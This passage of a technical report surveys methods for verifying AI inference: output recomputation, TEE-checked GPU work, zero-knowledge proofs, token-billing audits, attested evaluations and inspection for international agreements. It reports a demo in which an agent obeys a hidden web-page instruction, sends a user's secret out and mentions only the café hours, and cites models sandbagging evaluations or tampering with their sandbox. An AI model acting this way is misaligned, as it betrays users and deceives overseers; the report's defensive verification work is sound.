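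Rounding on an honest machine usually changes the winner only when the totals are nearly equal, so the gap is tiny. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest machines. It recomputes each token from the provider's own preceding text, so one early difference does not affect the rest of the comparison.

In tests of Token-DiFR, more than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest machines. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens, but usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit cache of intermediate results. A variant called Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed internal values, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, but like TOPLOC it does not check the choice of tokens.

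The verifier has to decide how much variation to accept, and a tolerance wide enough for more honest providers also lets dishonest ones deviate further without being caught. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Karvonen and colleagues found that an honest run with a different inference program deviated about as much as vLLM did with an 8-bit cache. They left that program out of their main baseline, but once the baseline included different GPUs, the standard score still could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

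These methods also require the verifier to hold the weights and see the prompt, so customers of a closed model cannot run them themselves. Token-DiFR also needs the seed and the sampling code, and Karvonen and colleagues did not test it with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Users of open models can already run spot checks at a temperature of 0, which requires no seed, but a dishonest provider could defeat these checks by using the approved model only for requests at that temperature.

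### A trusted processor that checks the GPU

A CPU's TEE can use Freivalds' algorithm to check matrix multiplications that it would be too slow to do itself. To check that A × B = C, the TEE picks a secret random vector w and compares A × (B × w) with C × w. For large matrices, this takes far less work than multiplying A by B.

Take A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], where semicolons separate the rows. The correct product C is [19 22; 43 50]. With w = (2, 1), B × w is (16, 22), and multiplying that by A gives (60, 136). C × w is also (60, 136). If the GPU returns 51 in place of 50, C × w becomes (60, 137) and the TEE rejects the result. If the GPU had access to w, it could return 44 and 48 as the second row, and the false result would pass because 2 × 44 + 48 = 136.

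Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference*, apply this idea to attention, the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. Their system, VeriAttn, works roughly as follows:

1. A program in a confidential VM copies the attention inputs to an ordinary GPU.
2. The GPU computes the attention scores, takes their exponentials and uses the results to weight the stored values.
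3. The program checks the exponentials. Since e^x × e^y = e^(x+y), the logarithm of a product of exponentials must equal the sum of their inputs. The program gives each term a secret weight so that errors are unlikely to cancel out.
4. It checks the final multiplication with a version of Freivalds' algorithm that allows for rounding, and uses the result only if both checks pass.

Earlier systems of this type made the TEE compute the exponentials, which required moving large tables back and forth. VeriAttn processed a 6,000-token prompt 2.6 to 3.4 times as fast as that approach. The checks took about a twentieth to an eleventh of the time the TEE would have needed to repeat the work. Chen and colleagues do not compare the complete system with an unprotected GPU, so these figures do not show how much speed a provider would lose by adopting it.

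The researchers injected errors in 1,000 trials for each of four checks. VeriAttn caught every error and rejected none of the clean runs. But the errors were random changes of at least 1 percent, and a careful attacker would try to stay within the rounding tolerance, which was twice the largest difference seen in honest runs.

VeriAttn works with any GPU, so the user does not have to trust the accelerator's firmware, driver or kernels to get a correct answer. The user still has to verify the confidential VM and trust the processor's maker. An owner who can read the TEE's memory through a physical attack may learn the secret vector and craft false results that pass the check. VeriAttn also does not keep the prompt or the weights confidential, because the GPU handles them in readable form.

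### Proofs that anyone can check

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For inference, the provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short value that ties the provider to those weights without disclosing them. The provider then proves that a response came from running those weights on the request. The customer can check the proof without having the weights or relying on a trusted chip.

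The main obstacle is proving time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would need more than 18 days. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a more recent system, FlashProve, has cut proving time to about 71 to 93 times the time a server with eight H100s takes to process the prompt.

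Song, an independent researcher, objects that these systems prove the wrong computation. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so zkLLM, FlashProve and others prove an integer version of the model, while the provider's GPUs run a version with 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point numbers. In the three-digit example, exact arithmetic gives "Call" a score of 1.4, above "Rest", but an honest provider's GPU that adds in the other order gets 1 and outputs "Rest". The provider cannot prove that output because the integer model would not have produced it.

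The objection is well founded. In most of Du's tests, even two 16-bit formats gave different outputs for at least half the prompts. A provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version, but Ong and colleagues write that converting a model for such proofs lowers its quality and prevents the use of optimised engines like vLLM.

FlashProve-Next, Song's alternative from November 2026, leaves the engine's arithmetic unchanged:

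1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and permitted rounding error of each operation.
2. The engine answers requests as usual while added software records intermediate values.
3. After each response, the provider commits to the record. A hash of that commitment selects random samples of the computation, so the provider cannot choose easy ones.
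4. The provider proves that each sampled operation, given its recorded inputs, produced a result within the permitted error.
5. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary CPU.

Since every sampled operation starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up over the whole model. Sampling reduces the work of proving but weakens the guarantee. By default, a provider could skip almost half of the computation or replace almost half of the tokens and still pass. If at least half of the operations are wrong, the probability that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tries 2⁶⁴ times has about a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of success. The default uses three groups of 105 samples. Lowering this 50 percent limit to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples in all and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

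Song argues that the default limit is enough to catch the most common ways to save money. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits put 68 percent of the computation, measured by cost, outside the permitted error. The limit is weaker for long prompts, because an operator can skip earlier tokens that barely affect the result. At about 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that an ideal cheater could skip 33 to 37 percent of the computation and stay within the permitted error, or over half if the engine does not record an extra value for each attention step.

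An honest provider can also fail the check. With PyTorch's default settings, NVIDIA's software adds some partial sums at 16-bit precision. This put 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows outside the limits, by a factor of up to 31. To avoid this, the provider has to change the setting or declare looser limits in advance. With suitable settings, Song found no false rejections in millions of checks.

Proving is still slow. A full proof for a 152-token sequence from Qwen3-0.6B took about 65 minutes on a consumer GPU and was 150 megabytes. A newer version with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a workstation GPU and produced an 8-megabyte proof, which a CPU checked in about 10 milliseconds. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version keeps all the private data hidden. Commercial models are hundreds of times larger, so the method could currently cover only occasional responses.

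### Checking the bill

Customers usually pay per token, and the provider or a broker counts the tokens. When a user gives an AI agent a task, the agent may make dozens of model calls through a broker that chooses among providers. The user sees one total, which can include hidden reasoning tokens.

Suppose an agent makes two calls, one using 300 tokens and the other 900. The broker submits the receipt for the larger call twice and leaves out the smaller one. Each receipt is genuine and the sum is correct, but the user pays for 1,800 tokens instead of 1,200. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, designed a protocol called TokenProv to detect this:

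1. The user signs an authorisation with a budget, the permitted models and a limit on the number of calls.
2. Each call gets its own identifier. The agent's software and the broker both sign a record when they hand the call over, and so do the broker and the provider.
3. The provider issues a receipt with the token counts and the charge.
4. An auditor matches every call that a provider accepted with exactly one receipt, then recalculates the total.

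In the example, the auditor finds two receipts for one call and none for the other. The provider can submit its handoff record directly, so a broker cannot hide a call by leaving it off the bill. But the auditor can match a call only if someone submits a record of it.

Matching receipts does not show that the token counts are true, because a provider can sign a false number. TokenProv therefore also has to tie the count to the computation. The provider can meter tokens inside a TEE, or commit to the details of the computation in the receipt and prove them later if the auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, postponing the proofs cut the protocol's overhead during service from 1.2 seconds to under 9 milliseconds.

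Throughput stayed between 94 and 107 percent of normal when receipts carried only the provider's signature. This is the weakest form of the protocol, in which the auditor still trusts the provider's count. The auditor rejected all 1,600 attack attempts in the researchers' tests, even though every one carried valid signatures.

### What answers cannot reveal

A stack can answer every request correctly and still copy the prompts. The intruder at NEAR AI could have read customers' requests without changing any reply, and an output check would not have detected it. Nor would it detect an operator who copies the weights to another machine or runs a second workload on the same accelerators between requests. Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof would not reveal these acts, because it covers only the relation between a request, a model and a response.

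Output checks can limit how much data someone smuggles out in the answers themselves, for example by encoding model weights in the choice of words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies output checking to this problem. Once the sampling seed is fixed, almost every token has only one acceptable value, which leaves little room for a hidden message. The check does not detect weights sent over an ordinary network connection.

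Unlike attestation, output checks can detect a wrong answer whatever caused it. Attestation would have accepted the software behind the faults in Anthropic's service in 2025, because the company had approved it. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar sampling fault, in which the engine chose 1 percent of tokens at random from the leading candidates, regardless of their scores. Token-DiFR detected the fault on Llama 3.1 8B, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it needed a different way of combining the gaps. Recomputation can also reveal weights that someone altered in memory after the machine passed attestation.

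Checking outputs can catch a fault only if the verifier does not have the same one. If the verifier runs the same engine with the same compiler bug, both machines make the same mistake and the check passes. Qin and colleagues note that a deterministic engine can be consistently wrong. A verifier can either match the provider's setup, which permits a tight tolerance, or use independent software, which can expose bugs that a matching setup would share but requires a looser tolerance.

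Random checks are good at finding widespread faults. If a routing bug affects 0.8 percent of requests, a random sample of 500 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one affected answer. The bug would hardly change an evaluation score on 500 questions, but recomputation checks each answer separately and may detect an affected answer if that answer is long enough. Targeted tampering is much harder to catch. If an operator alters only one answer and a verifier checks 1 percent of them, the verifier has a 99 percent chance of missing it.

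### Choosing and combining methods

| Method | What the verifier must have | What the verifier must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Evidence and reference values | The chip makers, and whoever guards the machine | A small slowdown in well-tuned services |
| TOPLOC | Weights, prompt, answer and the provider's records | Its own copy of the model | One extra pass over each answer it checks |
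| Token-DiFR | Weights, prompt, answer, seed and sampling code | Its own copy of the model | One extra pass, and often thousands of tokens |
| VeriAttn | Evidence from the CPU | The CPU's maker and the checking program | Moving and checking data at every attention step |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's commitment, the request, the response and the proof | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | Minutes to hours of proving, even for small models |

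For an open model, recomputation is the most practical way to check answers, because anyone can obtain the weights. For a closed model, the customer has to trust a chip maker, trust an auditor who holds the weights, or wait for proofs that need much less computation. Attestation is the only method in the table that can support a privacy claim.

Attestation and recomputation work well together because they fail in different ways. An owner who forges attestation evidence to serve a cheaper model must still produce answers that match the approved model's. But recomputation would not catch an owner who forges it to read prompts, so the combination protects correctness better than privacy.

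A provider of a closed model could also run the verifier inside a TEE. The verifier would hold the encrypted weights, recompute a random sample of answers and sign the results. Customers would check its evidence. The verifier could be small and change rarely, unlike a production engine, and neither the weights nor the prompts would have to leave protected machines. Customers would still need to know that the provider could not tamper with the verifier's hardware or choose which answers it checks.

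Proofs that require heavy computation can serve as a backup, as in TokenProv. The provider immediately commits to a record of each computation and proves only the few that an auditor later selects. The provider has to keep the records until the auditor selects, and the customer receives each answer before anyone knows whether it will pass.

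## Can attestation serve outside auditors and agreements on AI?

An AI provider that stands to lose from failing an inspection has a strong motive to deceive the auditor, regulator or rival government checking it, and the provider often owns the machines that produce the evidence. The provider also wants to keep its weights secret, and an auditor wants to keep its test questions secret, because a model that has trained on those questions scores higher than it should.

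### Audits inside a TEE

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a TEE that neither side can look into:

1. The TEE starts from a public image, creates a key pair and attests to both the image and the public key.
2. The provider checks the evidence and encrypts its model for that key. The auditor does the same with its test code and questions.
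3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces a single overall score.
4. It signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The statement goes into a transparency log.
5. Later, a TEE that serves users fetches the statement from the log and loads only a model with the same hash. It signs each answer together with the prompt, the model's hash and the audit score.

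Suppose the audited model has digest 31, and the log records a 2.4 percent rate of toxic answers for it. If the provider later tries to load a model with digest 45, the serving TEE stops. A user who gets a harmful answer from the audited model can show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

The researchers built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The prototype had to run on a CPU with limited memory, so they used Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They sent 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which tested general knowledge, summarisation and toxic output.

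| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary machine, four CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary machine, eight CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, 16-bit weights | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as a GPU, and it would need 15 hours to generate 100,000 tokens that the GPU generates in 8 minutes. The ratio of 21.7 that they report is for an ordinary four-core machine. The enclave itself caused little of the slowdown. It ran only 10 percent slower than an ordinary machine with the same number of cores, though it needed a larger machine at twice the hourly price. The researchers expect an overhead of about five times with a confidential GPU, but others have measured slowdowns of a few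 percent on H100s, which suggests the overhead could be much lower.

The protocol also lets a provider audit a rounded model and deploy the full one. A TEE does the rounding and signs a statement that links the hashes of the two models. This proves that the rounded model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype's tests, the 4-bit model scored 7.5 points lower on the knowledge test than the 16-bit one, although a difference in context size also contributed. An auditor concerned with the deployed model therefore has good reason to insist on testing it.

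### The double-blind pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of this kind on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it double-blind because the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts, designed to elicit content harmful in Singapore's context.

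*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026), the technical report on the pilot, describes a Google Cloud machine with Intel TDX and a single NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode. AVERI's prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, used only the old public model GPT-2 and part of a public biology dataset, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

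OpenMined's program PySyft managed the exchange. Each side checked the machine's evidence before uploading anything, and code could run only after both sides had approved it. Approval is difficult when the code is secret. The intended solution is to let each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions on an agreed list. If every function on the list does arithmetic inside the machine and none uses the network, the hidden code cannot send the prompts out.

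The pilot did not fully achieve this. Gemini's serving code relies on some proprietary Google functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering work. Some code was therefore neither inspected nor included on the list, and AVERI knew and accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild the guest operating system to confirm its measurement, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

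Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave protects its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude. The argument works well for two parties who rent a machine from a third. In the pilot, though, AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied the guest operating system and signed the attestation. Google also had physical custody of the machine, and memory encryption does not reliably protect against someone with physical access.

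The arrangement is more convincing as protection against accidents than against a determined owner, who could still get at the prompts. Prompts sent through an ordinary interface can end up in logs and later in training data. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. Such leaks are much less likely if the machine never sends readable prompts to Google's ordinary systems.

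The researchers did not publish the model's scores or a measured slowdown, and their figure of less than 5 percent overhead comes from NVIDIA. They found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

They also speculate that if an advanced model tried to change its own weights or sandbox during a test, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt. Load-time measurements would not trigger a halt, because later changes in memory don't alter them.

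### Is the tested stack the deployed one?

The pilot's evidence covers the machine that ran the test, but Google's customers send their prompts to other machines and get no evidence that would let them compare those machines with the tested one. A dishonest provider could therefore have one stack tested and sell another.

The serving step in *Attestable Audits* addresses this only if the provider also runs its public service in TEEs. The signed answers identify the weights, but they identify the system prompt, filters and numeric precision only if the measured image includes them. Even then, an auditor would still have to check that these are the same in the serving image as in the tested one.

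If the production servers are not attested, an auditor could sample the public service. The auditor would send prompts from ordinary accounts, then use the audited copy of the model in the enclave to check whether that model would have produced the answers. The provider must not be able to recognise these accounts, or it could serve the audited model only to them.

Even if the two stacks match perfectly, a provider can mislead an audit in two ways. One is to test many models and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a lab that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard before publishing the top scorer. If 27 equally good variants took a 500-question test with a standard error of 1.8 points, and their chance errors were independent, the best would score about 3.6 points too high by luck. A log of every audit would show the other 26 attempts.

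The model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Schnabl and colleagues cite research on models that deliberately underperform in evaluations. Such a model has the same digest during and after the audit. Keeping the questions secret prevents memorisation, but the model may still recognise the style of a safety test.

### How ready is attested inference for regulation?

Most rules on AI computing concern training. The EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what regulators could require at inference instead, and rates twenty mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale.

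| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Reports on a model's evaluations, unsigned | Currently deployable |
| Attested inference in a TEE | Near-term, roughly 2 to 3 years |
| A hardware-backed certificate for every answer | Requires research, roughly 5 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Requires research, roughly 5 to 10 years |

Ansari writes that the technology for attested inference already exists, but providers' product decisions hold it back. Ansari rated Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock from their documentation as of 22 May 2026. None offered attested inference through its ordinary interface, and Ansari adds that Anthropic and OpenAI "do not document confidential inference".

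That statement is too strong in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic had published research on the subject a year earlier. But *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for confidential inference, describes Anthropic's paper as a high-level overview without a deployable implementation, so Ansari is right that customers could not buy such a service. OpenAI has taken steps toward confidential AI since May. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, from November 2026, lists it among the companies working in the field and cites its September developer event.

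The choice of providers matters more than the date. Ansari left out Microsoft's Azure, reasoning that it mostly resells OpenAI's models, but Microsoft had announced a confidential inference service in September 2024. The sample also omits Apple, Meta and Google's Private AI Compute, which is a separate service from Vertex AI. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on LessWrong, describes all three companies' systems as already in production. Under Ansari's definition, a technology in production at a major provider is "currently deployable". The lower rating is still reasonable for the general-purpose interfaces that most businesses use, and those may be where a regulator most wants evidence.

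A service in production can still be hard for a regulator to check. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, including its AI safety modules and its hardened TPU platform, but the review excluded the AMD-based confidential computing platform. *OpenPcc* criticises the service because Google publishes neither the source code nor a binary that outsiders could inspect.

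Ansari also assesses attested inference against twelve kinds of adversary, which combine three levels of capability with four roles, such as the model's developer or the company that deploys it. Ansari finds it adequate against two, partly effective against six and inadequate against one, while the other three do not apply. A regulator mainly needs protection against a dishonest deployer, but Ansari finds the twenty mechanisms dependable only when the deployer cooperates.

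### Enforcing safety rules without reading every chat

Providers look for misuse by storing and reviewing conversations, which conflicts with promises of privacy. Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (August 2026) that Anthropic kept data for 30 days from business customers who wanted its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI took another approach, called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI says that automated software looks for patterns across a customer's related requests and returns limited safety signals, while its staff cannot see the content. Looking across requests matters because several that each look like ordinary research may together reveal preparations for a cyberattack.

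According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, and OpenAI still keeps images for manual review and reporting if they may show child sexual abuse.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without making routine human access the default. To apply this idea to regulation, a provider would put a required misuse filter in the measured image, so that every prompt has to pass through it. A regulator could then check from the attestation evidence which filter the provider runs, and at what threshold, without reading any conversations.

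Suppose 10 conversations in a million are dangerous, and the filter catches 9 of them but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. If people review every flagged conversation, they read about 1,009 out of a million. That is a large improvement on storing them all, but about 1,000 of the conversations they read come from people who have done nothing wrong.

Limited signals can also reveal a lot in combination. If the provider can choose what the filter looks for, 20 yes-or-no signals can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), enough to extract a six-digit passcode from a conversation. The evidence therefore has to cover what the filter looks for as well as the software that runs it. Tetali lists further problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. An appeal may require a person to read the conversation the system was meant to protect.

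### Accountable disclosure

Shumpei Shiina and colleagues at Acompany, where Imamura developed the proposal for auditing secret code, assume that some data has to leave the TEE, because an AI agent needs to search the web and a provider needs to investigate failures and abuse. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, they propose a rule called "confine or declare". User data stays inside the TEE by default, and software may send it out only after recording its exact contents, its recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read.

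Their system, CORDE, runs the log in a separate TEE. Before an agent sends a web search, it submits the query to the log and waits for confirmation. The log numbers each user's records in order. Suppose a user requests all their records, and the log returns a signed reply giving 5 as the latest number. If the provider delivers only 1, 2, 3 and 5, the user's software detects that record 4 is missing. A provider could also try to show the user a different log from the one that the inference service writes to, so the inference service uses its attested connection to identify the correct log's key to the user.

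The researchers demonstrated the benefit with an agent that held a user's secret. The user asked for a café's opening hours, and the café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address. The agent sent the secret and mentioned only the opening hours in its answer. CORDE did not stop the leak, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the secret.

The average time per task rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 percent, across 723 agent tasks run with Qwen3-32B on an H100. This slowdown is small for agents that spend most of their time generating text. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside tools matched a record in the log.

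CORDE's design assumes that the provider will avoid any cheating its users could detect. That is plausible for a company that depends on its reputation, but less so for one facing a large fine. A provider facing a fine could destroy the log and blame a crash, since users may be unable to tell the difference. CORDE also trusts the inference engine, vLLM, not to send data out by itself, and the intruder at NEAR AI took over a program of that type.

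Using CORDE for safety monitoring would also let a person planning an attack learn that the system had reported them, because users can read a record as soon as the log confirms it. Regulators could ask for a delay before such records become visible, but during that delay innocent users would also be unable to see what had left the TEE.

### Agreements between states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that certain data centres will run only approved models and will not train new ones. A wants to check B's data centres, but B refuses to reveal its model weights or its citizens' prompts, so attestation looks like a natural solution.

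Attestation works badly when state A uses it to check machines run by a rival, state B, because the evidence depends on the chip manufacturer. If the manufacturer is in B, B's government can order it to certify a chip that does not exist. If the manufacturer is in A, B has to let its rival's closed firmware handle some of its most sensitive data, and may suspect a hidden way to copy that data or switch the chips off. Even then, A could not fully trust the evidence, because B could physically tamper with the machines. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a highly capable state that runs the machines itself.

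Evidence also comes only from machines that B chooses to connect. A secret data centre produces none, so an agreement needs other ways to find and count chips, such as sales records, electricity data and site visits.

**Inspected hardware.** The two states could rely on simple monitoring devices that both have examined. B might deliver 100 devices, from which A's inspectors pick 20 at random to take apart before both sides seal and install the rest. If B had tampered with 5 of the 100, the inspectors would have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one. Dismantling more devices would raise that chance. Older, simpler chips are easier to examine under a microscope than a modern GPU, which is a good reason to use them in these devices.

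Inspectors could place network taps on the cables that connect a group of accelerators to everything else. A tap can store only a hash of the traffic, so that B cannot later change its account of what passed through and A does not see the contents. A tap can also limit bandwidth, which slows training much more than inference. Training a model with 70 billion weights across several groups can require each group to send about 140 gigabytes at every step. At a limit of 100 megabytes per second, that takes 23 minutes, while the same cable can carry 25,000 answers of 4 kilobytes every second. The limit does less to slow training methods that communicate rarely. Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because much of its computation is spent generating answers, which looks like ordinary inference.

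**Recomputation on trusted machines.** Inspectors could choose hashes at random and require B to supply the matching requests, answers and weights to a small cluster that both sides have inspected. The cluster would check the data against the recorded hashes, rerun the work and report only whether the answers agree within a tolerance. B would want the cluster on its own territory and without a network connection, because the cluster would hold B's secrets.

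Recomputation covers only work that B declares, so inspectors also have to account for the accelerators' time. A thousand accelerators provide 24,000 hours of computing a day. If B's declared requests would take 15,000 of those hours, B has to show that the other 9,000 were idle. Otherwise B could use those hours for a forbidden experiment and keep the results inside the group until inspectors leave.

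The case for building on existing attestation is mostly practical, since recent CPUs and GPUs already support it, whereas states would have to design, inspect and install taps and trusted clusters. It would also be hard to keep secret the forging of evidence across thousands of machines. States could reduce their dependence on a single manufacturer by requiring two signatures over the same measurement, one from each side's hardware. Ansari suggests that states could establish a shared certification authority, which no single country can build alone.

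However, A might inspect less after seeing valid signatures, even if B had forged them. A shared authority would still have to certify keys made at a factory in one of the countries. Two signatures also add little if B physically controls both chips.

These objections are decisive when the government itself might cheat, so an agreement with such a government should not depend on attestation from ordinary chips. They are weaker when a government wants to keep its promise but does not trust its own companies. B's government could require attestation from every large data centre on its territory, and it would have less reason to fear the chip's manufacturer if that company were subject to its laws. A would then rely on taps and recomputation to check B's government, and B's government would use attestation to find violations by companies before A does.
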